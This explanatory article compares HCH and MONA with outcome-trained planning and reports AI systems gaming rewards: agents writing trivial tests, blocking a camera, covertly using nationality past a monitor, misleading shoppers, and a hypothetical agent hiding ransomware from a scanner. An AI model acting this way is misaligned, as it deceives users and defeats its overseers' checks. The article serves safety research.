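# HCH (Humans Consulting HCH) as an Alternative to Outcome-Trained Planning

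## What HCH is and what it would replace

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealised procedure for answering hard questions. A person who receives a question can ask exact copies of themselves smaller questions. Each copy can do the same, so the work spreads through a tree of people who each handle a small piece. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), introduced the name in January 2016. Nobody can build HCH exactly as he defined it, because it requires perfect copies of a person, but a real system might come close.

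One possible use for HCH is long-range planning. Developers commonly train a machine to plan ahead by letting it try courses of action, scoring the results and adjusting the machine towards whatever scored well. This can produce very capable planners, but their plans may work for reasons that no person understands, or may earn high scores in ways that the designers never wanted. In a plan from HCH, all the foresight would come from people's small individual judgements.

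### Reinforcement learning and two kinds of foresight

Learning from scores in this way is reinforcement learning. As Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the basic terms, an agent (the system that learns) interacts with an environment (everything outside it). The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation, or state. A reward function gives a number for taking a particular action in a particular state. The aim is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards over the whole run:

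V(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(sₙ, aₙ) ]

Here s is a state, a is an action and R is the reward. E is the average over everything that might happen while the agent follows the policy, and V is the value of the policy from the starting state s₀. A chess program might receive 1 for a win and 0 for every move before it, so the early moves matter only for their effect on whether it wins. Outcome training is reinforcement learning that rewards a system for the results of its whole course of action.

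*MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback* (Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, 2025) distinguishes two ways an agent can come to take account of the future. In the first, "foresight-via-optimization", training passes later rewards back to the earlier actions that made them possible, and the agent learns to favour those actions whether or not any person can see the connection. Reinforcement learning normally gets most of its power this way. In the second, "foresight-via-reward", an overseer, who may be a person or another system, judges how useful each action is likely to be and immediately rewards the agent accordingly.

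Their blog post accompanies a Google DeepMind paper on a training method that relies on the second kind alone. The method is MONA, or Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. "Myopic" means that training considers only the reward for the present action, and "approval" is the overseer's forecast of the action's future usefulness. The two rules for choosing an action differ in one term:

- Outcome training: maximise the reward now plus the expected sum of later rewards (often with a discount on distant ones).
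- MONA: maximise the reward now plus the overseer's approval.

Suppose an agent runs a small shop. Today it can sell ice cream, for a reward of 3, or repair the freezer, for a reward of 0. The repair would bring in 10 tomorrow, and without it tomorrow's reward would be 0. An agent trained on outcomes learns to repair the freezer, because that gives a total of 10 instead of 3. A myopic agent without approval considers only today's rewards, so it sells ice cream. Now suppose an overseer, who has not seen tomorrow's takings, forecasts that the repair is worth 8 and gives the myopic agent that much approval for it. The agent then compares 3 with 8 and repairs the freezer because of the overseer's forecast, rather than tomorrow's actual reward.

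The difference appears when the agent can also rewire the till today so that it records 20 in false sales tomorrow. Outcome training favours this option. An overseer who sees no good reason to rewire a till gives the action no approval, so its score stays at 0, even if the overseer would have believed tomorrow's false figures. A myopic agent can still gain approval by making a bad action look good today, as Farquhar, Lindner and Shah acknowledge.

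Relying on an overseer's foresight also has a drawback, which *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) illustrates with the Go program AlphaGo. In its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's 37th move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. No human overseer could have predicted the move's worth, so training on approval would probably not have taught AlphaGo to play it. In Go, the reward measures exactly what the designers want, which is winning, so a baffling strategy that earns high reward is a good strategy. Where the reward is an imperfect measure, such a strategy could be a discovery or it could be reward hacking, which is behaviour that earns high reward but that the designers would reject if they understood it. People cannot reliably tell which.

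### Hugh and the question-answering machine

*Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018, reposted from his text of 29 January 2016) defines HCH using a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. When Hugh asks it a question, the machine gives exactly the answer Hugh would give if he had the machine. The definition is recursive because the Hugh whom the machine imitates also has a machine, which imitates a Hugh with a machine, and so on without end. The name is recursive too, since the last letter of HCH stands for HCH.

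Rafael Harth pointed out in a comment on the post that the definition has two settings: which human to copy and how long each copy may think. HCH is therefore a family of procedures. Copying a careless Hugh who has ten minutes to think gives a different procedure from copying a prudent Hugh who has a day.

Christiano offered HCH as the best way he knew to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", meaning roughly what a person would conclude with far more thought and help than they can actually get. That phrase alone is too vague to build towards. It doesn't specify how much more thought the person gets, and someone who had spent ten thousand years on a question might end up with different values. HCH makes the idea definite by limiting how long each copy of Hugh can think, while the tree as a whole can still do centuries of work. Christiano conceded in the same passage that the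 definition has "plenty of problems".

Christiano had worked out the idea more formally in a forerunner, *implementing our considered judgment*, in which a person has a few days to answer a question using all the normal tools and an oracle. If J is the oracle and R[J] is the set of answers the person gives with its help, then the oracle holds the person's considered judgment when J = R[J], meaning that further reflection with the oracle's help changes none of the answers. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists if answers may be random, but not that there is only one. When a reader raised the same point about HCH, Christiano agreed that HCH is not uniquely defined for questions that never reach a stopping point, and that ruling out the bad solutions would take work.

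Chess shows how the scheme can reach a correct answer. To find out whether White wins from some position, the person lists White's moves and asks the oracle, for each one, whether White wins from the position that follows. If the position is checkmate, the person can answer without asking the oracle. Correct answers about checkmates lead to correct answers one move earlier, and so on back to the start, though drawn games that loop need some care. *Implementing our considered judgment* also covers messier questions, such as how best to get to the moon, but it offers no proof that those answers will be good, only an expectation. Planning was already part of the idea, since the machine that Christiano wanted to build would ask J "What should the machine do?" and then do it.

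A small tree for a planning question might look like this, with the first Hugh at the top and two levels of copies below him:

```
What is the cheapest way to keep a bridge open here for 45 years?
├── How long does one repair last?
│   ├── What damage did the last inspection find?
│   └── How soon does damage of that kind return after a repair?
└── What would a repair cost, and what would a new bridge cost?
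    ├── What does one repair cost?
    └── What does a new bridge cost, if it has to last 45 years?
```

The four copies at the bottom answer directly. One finds that the inspection reported rust in the supports, and another that such rust comes back after about fifteen years. The Hugh above them concludes that a repair lasts fifteen years. In the other branch, the two copies answer that a repair costs 5 million and a new bridge 12 million, and the Hugh above them passes both figures up. The first Hugh calculates that 45 years would take three repairs, for a total of 15 million, and recommends the new bridge. Seven copies of Hugh took part, and only the first saw the whole question. None of them had to build a bridge and wait to see what happened. But if the copy who estimated how soon the rust returns had said thirty years, two repairs for a total of 10 million would have looked cheaper,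 and the copies above could not have detected the mistake from their arithmetic.

The tree ends only because some copies answer without asking anyone. The reader Vaniver noted in the discussion of Christiano's post that if every Hugh passed his question on unchanged, the tree would grow forever and never produce an answer. To avoid this, each Hugh answers the questions he can and decomposes harder ones into subquestions whose answers he can combine. HCH thus depends on factored cognition, the hypothesis that difficult thinking can be done through many short, separate pieces of work, each with limited context.

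Real systems would replace the copies with a trained model. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes HCH as the limit that such training would approach with unlimited data, model size and time.

### Judging actions in advance

HCH belongs to a line of proposals for judging a machine's actions before their outcomes are known. In December 2014 Christiano described approval-directed agents, which estimate how highly an overseer would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, and take the action with the highest expected rating. At chess, such an agent would play the moves its overseer thinks are good, even when those moves are not good. A better overseer therefore makes a better agent. About fourteen months later, HCH offered a way to let the overseer think much more without handing the judgement to someone else.

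*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), from the research organisation Ought, contrasts supervising outcomes with supervising process, using the example of a system that advises a business. Developers could train a neural network on trades, product launches and hiring decisions according to the returns that followed, so that it learns actions that look good in hindsight. Or they could train it to imitate actions that look good to a human supervisor who has used AI tools to examine each decision thoroughly in advance. Ought also describes a middle course, in which the system imitates human choices but uses predicted long-term figures to decide between options that look about equally good.

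Ought's case for foresight rests on more than safety. For forecasts over decades, or for government policy, outcomes arrive too late or cost too much to serve as training data, so a system for such tasks has to learn from judgements about the reasoning. Ought expected this to work only if people could break long tasks into short ones that make sense on their own. HCH depends on the same kind of decomposition.

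Farquhar and colleagues cite Christiano's approval-directed agents as a conceptual target similar to their own, which they turned into a training objective, MONA, and tested in three small environments. In the comments under the blog post, one of them traced the idea to Christiano or his writings and to the researcher Jonathan Uesato, both of whom Ought had also credited. MONA goes further than process feedback. If a developer rewards every step in advance but runs ordinary reinforcement learning on those rewards, an early step still earns credit for the approval that later steps receive, and MONA removes that credit.

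It also restricts what may go into approval. According to Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, the overseer may use the agent's own explanation, a prediction market or thousands of hours of research into what an action would probably do, but not what the action actually did. A tree of people answering "How useful is this step likely to be?" would satisfy that condition, as long as none of them sees the results.

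Steven Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, accepts the use of approval but rejects HCH's tree. IDA, or iterated distillation and amplification, is Christiano's family of methods for training systems of this kind, and Byrnes doubts that it could produce very powerful AI. He still sees promise in having the overseer's present judgement evaluate plans, because an overseer who has not yet been brainwashed would disapprove of a plan to brainwash them. He sees two remaining difficulties. A useful agent considers far too many plans for a person to inspect, so a learned substitute has to evaluate them, and the substitute cannot judge ideas beyond the person's knowledge. Christiano's methods offer answers to both, but Byrnes does not find them convincing.

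### The 2025 suggestion and two roles for the tree

The proposal to replace outcome training with HCH comes from a reader's comment under the post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah. In the reader's setup, a weaker model that people have reason to trust makes the decisions, and a stronger, untrusted model advises it. The stronger model's reward depends on whether the weaker one likes the advice, not on how well things go afterwards. In the first version, the weaker model could learn from results, but the reader then had doubts and added an edit: "Maybe the weaker model uses HCH or something safer than foresight-via-optimization RL."

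The reader suggested this without specifying whom the tree would copy, how it would split up a planning question, or how anyone would train a model to stand in for it. One of MONA's authors replied mainly about the prior question of whether to train the weaker model at all.

A planning system could use HCH in two ways. In the first, HCH writes the plan. The question at the top of the tree is what to do, and the answer is the plan. The bridge example and Christiano's machine, which queries HCH about what it should do, both work this way. Every idea in the plan then has to occur to some copy of Hugh.

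The tree could instead approve the steps of another system. A learner proposes an action, and the tree's estimate of how useful it would be becomes the learner's reward. The learner may come up with steps that no copy of Hugh would have thought of, provided that the copies can recognise their value. But it also has an incentive to make its steps look better than they are. Speed matters less in this role because the tree has to work only during training, and Farquhar and colleagues allow for approval that takes far longer than anyone could wait when the system is in use. Hubinger similarly lists training on approval separately from training a model to imitate a person who has a model's help.

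In the reader's scheme, the weaker model makes the final decision, and its evaluation of the stronger model's advice serves as that model's reward. HCH would fill both roles.

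## Decide whether outcome training is too risky for the task

HCH takes more labour than outcome training and may produce weaker plans. It is therefore worth considering only where outcome training could teach a machine to follow plans that people would reject if they understood them, and where people might not notice that this had happened.

### How reward reaches earlier actions

Farquhar and colleagues write the aim of each kind of training as an equation. At step i, the agent is in state sᵢ and takes action aᵢ, and T is the last step of the run. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less.

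| Training | What the agent's choice of aᵢ should maximise |
|---|---|
| Outcome training | r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[ γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + … + γᵀ⁻ⁱ r(s_T, a_T) ] |
| One-step training | r(sᵢ, aᵢ) |
| MONA | rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ) |

In the last row, rᴵ is the immediate reward from the task and rᴬ is the overseer's approval. One-step training is outcome training with γ set to 0.

Value iteration, a simple method of outcome training, shows how later rewards reach earlier actions. It begins at the end of the run, where only the immediate reward counts, and works backwards with the rule

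V_t(s) = max over a of E[ r(s, a) + V_{t+1}(s′) ]

where s′ is the state that follows. The value of a state is the most that the agent can get from the immediate reward and the value of the next state together. Each application of the rule extends the agent's foresight by one step. Language models learn differently, by trying many runs and becoming more likely to repeat the actions in runs that scored well, but the effect is similar. In both cases, an early action gets the same credit whether the later rewards came from good work or from a fault in the scoring.

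One example of this is Camera Dropbox, a small simulated world adapted from a 2015 example by the researcher Stuart Armstrong. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in the bottom left corner. The designers want it to push one box into the hole. A camera at the other end of the bottom row points at the hole, and the run ends when the camera detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 points for each step. A run lasts at most 50 steps.

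The agent can cheat by pushing a box in front of the camera. It can then push the other box into the hole without ending the run, and score again with the box that blocked the view. Suppose the honest route takes 6 steps and the cheat takes 16:

- Honest: 1 − 6 × 0.01 = 0.94
- Cheat: 2 − 16 × 0.01 = 1.84

The step penalty can never remove the incentive to cheat, because a cheat that uses all 50 steps still scores 1.50 and an honest run always scores less than 1.

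When the agent is about to block the camera, with 12 of its 16 steps left, cheating is worth 2 − 0.12 = 1.88 and the best honest alternative is worth at most 0.99. Value iteration therefore leads the agent to block the camera. In one-step training without approval, blocking the camera scores −0.01, the same as every other step that puts no box in the hole, so the agent has no reason to prefer it.

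Farquhar and colleagues call such a plan multi-step reward hacking. The agent gets a high total reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. Blocking the camera earns nothing unless the agent then pushes in both boxes, which it can do only if the camera is blocked. Single-step reward hacking needs only one undesired action, as when a chatbot flatters a user and gets a good rating.

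A task with several steps gives an agent more ways to cheat, and early steps can spoil the checks on later ones. In Filan's interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper, adds that over a long run an agent can gradually reach situations that people do not understand, where they may trust the score more than their own judgement.

### What the agent has an incentive to control

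Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about how MONA changes an agent's incentives. They use a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what affects what, and certain points, called utility nodes, stand for the rewards that training maximises. An agent has a control incentive over something if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a utility node. Roughly, the agent could score higher by controlling it. Their Theorem 3.1 states that when an agent takes action aᵢ:

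- An outcome-trained agent has a control incentive over all the states sᵢ, …, s_T and all the rewards rᵢ, …, r_T.
- A MONA agent has a control incentive over sᵢ, rᴵᵢ and rᴬᵢ, but over none of the later states sᵢ₊₁, …, s_T or later rewards rᵢ₊₁, …, r_T.

The proof follows the arrows in this diagram, where sᵢ is the state that the action directly affects. Under outcome training, the chain aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ links the action to every later reward. Under MONA, the action still changes the future, but later rewards are no longer utility nodes for that action, so the chain doesn't end at a utility node. A MONA agent in Camera Dropbox could still block the camera and later score twice, but the step that blocked the camera would get no credit for the second box.

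Under the theorem, a MONA agent can still have an incentive to influence rᴬᵢ, the overseer's approval for the current step, so it may choose actions that merely look useful. The same would be true if a tree of people gave the approval instead of one person. However, the agent has no incentive to use the current step to prepare to win more approval later.

Filan raised a deeper objection, from a 2020 post by the researcher Richard Ngo. An overseer judges an action by imagining its results. If the actual result would fool the overseer, the imagined one may fool them too. In Ngo's example, an AI writes the opening paragraph of a book. The overseer pictures a book that sells well, misses that it would be propaganda for AI, and approves the paragraph. Lindner agreed that a harmful long-term plan could in principle earn the most approval. But he thought training was unlikely to find one, because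 the early steps of such a plan usually look odd for the task and so get less approval than ordinary steps.

The two of them narrowed the disagreement to how much the overseer can foresee. An overseer who doesn't see that a step will pay off gives it no special approval, and one who sees both the payoff and the bad means will object. The problem arises when the overseer foresees the payoff but not the means. Lindner thought this would rarely happen to a person who simply imagines the future, but he accepted that it could happen with a prediction market. It could also happen in HCH if one copy estimates a plan's profit and no copy asks how the plan would make that profit.

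An incentive is also different from behaviour. A model may have picked up a tendency to cheat before this training began, and MONA only stops the training from encouraging multi-step cheating. Nor can the researchers prove that short-sighted training rules out any particular class of hacks, since an agent may stumble on the first step of a hack because it also happens to pay at once. They give a small counterexample to the idea that less foresight always means less reward. In Lindner's version of it, an agent chooses between two paths with these rewards:

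- Upper path: 1, −10, 100 (total 91)
- Lower path: −1, 10, −100 (total −91)

An agent that looks one step ahead takes the upper path, while an agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9 and takes the lower path, which turns out far worse. To prove anything general, the researchers would have to assume that such reversals are rare, and Lindner said they had found no set of assumptions they were happy with.

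### The comparison in three environments

To see whether these incentives matter in practice, Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary outcome training in three environments. In two of them, the agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and each episode (a complete run of the task) had two steps. Both methods used the same rewards in these two environments, but only outcome training let the reward for the second step influence what the agent learned to do in the first. The reward for the first step served as the approval.

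**Writing tests and code.** The agent receives a programming problem in plain English, writes ten tests for a solution, and then writes the solution. A fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash scores the tests for validity and correctness, but it isn't told to check whether they cover the whole problem. The reward for the solution depends on how many of the agent's own tests it passes. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and ran each method with ten random seeds, which vary the order of the problems and the model's random choices.

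The outcome-trained agent learned to repeat one easy test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, every test used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, so a program that returned its input unchanged passed them all. Later in training, the agent switched to writing programs that always returned the same value. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on thorough tests that the researchers had kept back. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but wrote better programs, including one that sorted the list.

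Filan asked why MONA did not also lead to easy tests, since an easy test can be correct. Lindner answered that the model scoring the tests probably scored broader ones slightly higher, despite its instructions, and that the team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. MONA's success here may therefore depend on an overseer with at least a vague sense that ten identical tests are strange. Lindner considers such an overseer a fair model of a human judge. MONA did nothing to stop the agent from cheating within the second step by writing a program that listed the expected answer to each test. The researchers discouraged this by penalising long programs.

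The agent first summarises a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the application from the summary alone. A separate model reads each summary and penalises references to nationality. The researchers generated the data so that the "correct" decision always matched the applicant's nationality, and matched the sign of their cash flow (income minus expenses) 70% of the time. A correct decision earns 1 and an incorrect one earns −1. An agent that doesn't use nationality can therefore average at most 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4, while one that does can average 1.

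Across five seeds, the MONA agent scored roughly 0.4 and the outcome-trained agent scored higher. Both agents' penalties for mentioning nationality stayed below 0.002 out of a maximum of 1. The researchers then changed only the nationality on each application, which left the correct decision the same. The outcome-trained agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's did not. The outcome-trained agent had been using nationality in a way that the monitoring model failed to detect.

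Two further findings complicate this result. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality. It still used nationality covertly, so the monitor probably didn't cause the secrecy. The researchers think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality. They also had an untrained copy of the model make the decisions from the agent's summaries. Early in training, the agent did little better than this copy, which suggests that most of the hack came from the summaries alone. The agent's advantage grew later, as its two steps came to work together, and only this later behaviour clearly fits the definition of multi-step reward hacking.

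In Camera Dropbox, the MONA agent trained with value iteration pushed in one box, as the designers intended, while long-horizon agents trained the same way learned to block the camera. Small neural networks, trained ten times with each method, showed the same difference. In another test, MONA training began with an agent that always cheated, and the agent unlearned the cheat. MONA must therefore do more than steer an agent's early exploration away from cheating. The approval came from a simulated overseer who knew how to complete the task properly, which real overseers may not know.

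The team's fourth environment gave no such contrast, and it shows that outcome training does not always learn a hack that would increase reward. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected outcome training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this and earned more by it, but under both methods they ended up bidding as high as their limits allowed. The researchers suspect that the long episodes and the two agents learning at once made training too difficult.

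The three successful environments therefore show that outcome training can produce these failures, and that MONA can prevent them with the same rewards. They provide little evidence of how often the failures would occur in ordinary use, because the researchers designed each environment around a particular hack. In the programming task, they told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it would have something to learn. Lindner said the main thing the project had not achieved was a realistic demonstration.

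### When the forecast is the problem

MONA has an overseer judge actions before seeing their results. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that judging actions this way can itself teach a model to mislead people. The paper studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a chatbot's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Raters who haven't seen an answer's consequences have to predict them, and the answer can distort their prediction.

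Their remedy is to simulate the consequences and show them to the rater first. The difference lies in whose beliefs determine the expected benefit:

- **Foresight value:** the average benefit to the user, given what the person believes after talking to the chatbot.
- **Hindsight value:** the average benefit to the user, given what a simulator predicts without having read the conversation.

The simulator may be wrong, but the chatbot cannot make it wrong in a flattering direction.

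Liang and colleagues tested this mainly with a shopping assistant. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and buys one of three products or nothing. Only the assistant can see all the features. Buying nothing has a utility of 0, and buying a product without the required feature has a utility of −1. Otherwise the utility is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so an ideal purchase gets 1. A larger language model played the customers and simulated what happened after each purchase.

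When trained on ratings given straight after the conversation, an assistant built on Llama-2-7B reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but customers' true utility fell to −0.71. In one example, an assistant trained this way claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. With simulated hindsight, satisfaction was only 0.41, but utility rose to 0.18. Utility still reached 0.12 when the assistant's own, weaker model simulated the hindsight.

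The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with two versions of another assistant. The participants rated the assistant from 1 to 5, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, rated the assistant again, and chose whether to return the item.

| Feedback used in training | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
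| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

People liked the two assistants almost equally until they found out what they had bought, which is a serious concern for anyone who plans to use approval. Lindner described ordinary training on human feedback as already a kind of MONA, since developers typically optimise one response at a time against a person's judgement.

In response to an early version of the study, Farquhar and colleagues argued that Liang and colleagues address flattery, a single-step hack, while MONA addresses multi-step hacks, which can return when the overseer judges with hindsight. When Farquhar's team tried approval that depended on what a fixed copy of the model decided afterwards, the loan agent again learned to use nationality. They recommend keeping the overseer's judgement independent of outcomes and reducing single-step hacks by other means, such as giving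 the overseer better help.

That answer is reasonable, but it leaves a large task for the overseer. Everything the shoppers knew about the products came from the assistant. Someone who could look up the specifications would have caught the false claim about 8K resolution. A tree that judges a plan only from the planner's own description would have the same problem as the shoppers, no matter how many copies it contained.

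Simulated hindsight also becomes harder to use as plans get longer. Liang and colleagues prove that if a rater sees N further steps, the estimated difference in value between two policies is within

γᴺ⁺¹ (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

of the true difference, where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards for a step. If γ is 0.5, ten steps leave an error of at most about 0.001 times the range of rewards. If γ is 0.99, so that the distant future matters a great deal, the same ten steps allow an error of almost 90 times that range. The bound is a worst case, but it shows why a short simulation that works for buying a television may be of little use for a plan that takes decades. The researchers themselves expect complex processes with many stages to need more elaborate simulation.

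### Reward hacking in current models

Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking before it did serious harm, and should increase monitoring first. Reward hacking has persisted in more recent tests, but its frequency varies greatly between models and tasks.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often models exploited flaws in tasks that required software tools. The rate was 0% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, 0.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, compares R1-Zero's rate with the 0.6% rate for DeepSeek-V3, a sibling model without R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. The difference suggests that the reinforcement learning made cheating more common, but the comparison covers only one family of models.

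Results on programming tasks were less reassuring. *Coding or Cheating?* (November 2026) tested eight models three times on each of twenty tasks. Signs of reward hacking appeared on eighteen of the tasks, although on one of them the suspicious behaviour was probably ordinary engineering. More models tended to attempt reward hacking on harder tasks. The study reports Claude Opus 4.8 separately and concludes that recent Claude models no longer show the reward hacking that users had reported in earlier ones.

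That improvement may not extend to every setting. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played text games repeatedly and remembered the earlier games. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro all hacked the games, while Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5 did not. The models often needed several games to discover the hack, so a test that ends after one attempt could miss this behaviour. A model that had used the hack once almost always used it again.

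A low rate of reward hacking during training can also be misleading. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a score, PRIME, that measures signs that a model is learning to pursue a faulty reward. Among versions of a model that hacked less than 5% of the time, those with high PRIME scores hacked 37% of the time later in training. Versions that already hacked 15–30% of the time but had low PRIME scores reached only 25%.

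All these tests count hacks that the testers knew how to recognise. They help a developer decide whether ordinary monitoring can cope with today's coding agents, but cannot measure how often models follow bad strategies that nobody recognises, which is the problem MONA addresses.

### Making the choice

A designer should begin with how well the results can be measured. If the score captures everything that matters, as in Go, outcome training is the better choice. If the score leaves something out, the designer has to rely on noticing bad plans and correcting the reward. According to Farquhar and colleagues, this works only if people can:

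- tell that the behaviour is bad
- find a correction that does not ruin the agent
- switch the agent off and replace it
- do all this before serious harm occurs.

Developers can usually meet these conditions for a coding assistant whose work they review. But with the plan to keep a bridge open for 45 years, people might not discover a mistake until long after they could have corrected it.

The harm from an unnoticed failure matters as much as its likelihood. Farquhar and colleagues imagine that an agent trained to make money with a computer discovers it can email people ransomware. A scanner that checks outgoing code catches this. If the developers then penalize the agent during outcome training whenever the scanner raises an alarm, the agent may learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. The researchers compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic,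 which leaves the resistant bacteria. They suggest that MONA may also be necessary for less advanced systems if the designer cannot tolerate even a few disguised failures and does not trust the monitor to catch them all.

The designer has to weigh this against the loss in performance from using MONA. MONA almost by definition earns less measured reward than outcome training, and it would probably miss discoveries like AlphaGo's move 37. The loss in real usefulness is harder to predict. In the programming experiment, MONA was no less useful, because the extra reward from outcome training came from cheating. Lindner expects MONA to be capable of significantly superhuman work, since people can often recognise a good research proposal that they would never have thought of. But he has no measurements from realistic tasks to support this, and the advantage of judging plans rather than inventing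 them disappears when HCH has to write the plan itself.

Designers can also combine the two methods by training on rewards for a fixed number of steps and using approval for everything beyond them. In Camera Dropbox, longer horizons tended to make the agent more capable but also made cheating more likely. When the researchers changed the boxes so that blocking the camera took more work, the agent could look further ahead without learning to cheat. Designers of real systems will not know how many steps the shortest dangerous hack needs, so they would have to guess cautiously.

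The loss also depends on how much outcome training could have helped. For the bridge, the results would come too late to train on, so choosing HCH gives up little. A trading agent gets a profit figure every day, so the loss could be large. To choose HCH there, the designer would need good reason to fear profitable schemes that no one would detect.

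## Set up the tree and put a planning question through it

A hospital has twelve months to move its patient records from an old computer system to a new one. It will do this only once, so nobody can train a planner on the results of a hundred attempts, and a bad plan could leave a nurse without a patient's list of allergies. HCH could write the plan, but the definition with Hugh and his machine leaves most practical matters open. The designer has to choose settings for the tree before anyone puts the question to it. For this imaginary hospital, they might be:

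| Setting | Choice |
|---|---|
| Person | Hugh, who runs the hospital's operations and has moved one clinic's records before |
| Time per question | 15 minutes |
| Subquestions | 4 from each copy above the bottom level |
| Depth | 4 levels |
| Messages | About a page of text, with links to longer documents |
| Answering unaided | At the fourth level, or earlier if Hugh already knows the answer |

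The full tree has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 answers, which take about 21 hours of work at 15 minutes each. If all the copies on a level work at the same time, and each copy's 15 minutes include both splitting the question and combining the answers, the hospital has its plan in about an hour.

### Choosing the settings

Christiano noted that choosing a more guarded person for the tree makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect that person's interests. For example, a very cautious Hugh might refuse to recommend any date for the move, which would be safe but wouldn't help anyone plan it.

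The person also has to know how to use the help. *Implementing our considered judgment* gives the example of a four-year-old with the same kind of oracle. The child would not think to ask "How should I approach this question?", so the child's views on political economy would probably not improve. An adult's gaps in knowledge matter too, because every copy has them. If Hugh doesn't know that the pharmacy keeps its own list of drug allergies, none of the 85 copies knows either, though one might find the list mentioned in a document.

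The 15-minute limit comes from Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, which reviews ways to build a strong problem-solver out of short pieces of human work. A short limit forces people to write down their reasoning, so others can inspect it, but they spend a larger share of their time reading enough to understand the question.

In the ideal version of HCH, answers to subquestions arrive instantly, but real people would have to wait for them. If the clock stops while they wait, they get extra time to think, which defeats the purpose of the time limit. They could instead write a small program in advance to combine the answers, but then they couldn't react to anything unexpected. Ought prefers to stop the clock and give the returned answers to a second person, who continues from the first person's notes.

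Adding even one subquestion per question or one level greatly increases the number of answers a tree needs. The hospital's tree would need 156 answers with five subquestions per question instead of four, or 341 with four subquestions and a fifth level. A reader asked Christiano how hard a problem HCH could solve with a tree of ten levels and ten subquestions per question. That tree would need more than a billion answers.

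Ought suggests controlling the tree's size with a budget, which also lets a copy give more to harder subquestions. With a budget of 85 answers, the first Hugh uses one himself and gives 21 to each of his four subquestions. A copy with 21 uses one and gives 5 to each of its four, and a copy with 5 uses one and gives 1 to each of its four. A copy with a budget of 1 must answer unaided. Copies return whatever they don't use, so if the question about staff training needs only 9 answers, Hugh can use the other 12 elsewhere.

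A copy has to stop when the budget runs out, but it may be better to stop sooner. In *The Art of SOCRATIC QUESTIONING* (2023), a language model generates subquestions for itself and answers when its confidence is high, or when it reaches a limit on depth or the number of rounds. Hugh could follow the same rule, though an overconfident Hugh would stop too early. A copy who reaches the limit without a good answer should be free to say so, so that the copy above can try another approach instead of building on a guess.

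The designer could also use a chain instead of a tree. In the chain Ought describes, each person improves the previous person's draft and leaves notes for the next. Eighty-five copies of Hugh could write the hospital's plan this way, and each would see the whole draft. But they would have to work one after another, which would take 21 hours, and the draft could be no longer than a person can read and improve in 15 minutes.

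### Weak and strong HCH

In the original definition, Hugh asks the machine a question and gets one answer. If he asks something else, a fresh copy starts with only the new question. *Epistemology of HCH* explains that people now call this weak HCH, because Christiano extended the definition in a later post, *Strong HCH*.

Strong HCH allows continuing exchanges. Suppose Hugh asks which months are bad for switching systems, hears that December to February are the worst, and then wonders about the first week of December. In weak HCH, he would have to explain the whole matter to a new copy, but in strong HCH he can return to the copy who answered before and still has the reasons in mind. He can also refer other copies to that one. Ought describes each reply as coming with a pointer to the state of the person who gave it, and Hugh can send follow-up questions to any earlier state as often as he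 likes.

Pointers also let copies work on material too large for any one of them to read. Ought's example is a list of a million items, which wouldn't fit in a message. The hospital might have 400,000 patient records. Hugh could ask, "Does [the old records] contain any allergies that [the new format] has no place for?", where each pair of brackets is a pointer. The copy who receives the question can open a pointer or pass it on unopened. Opening the first might reveal twelve more pointers, one for each ward, and the copy could then ask the same question about each. The hospital's tree needs pointers, but otherwise it can use weak HCH.

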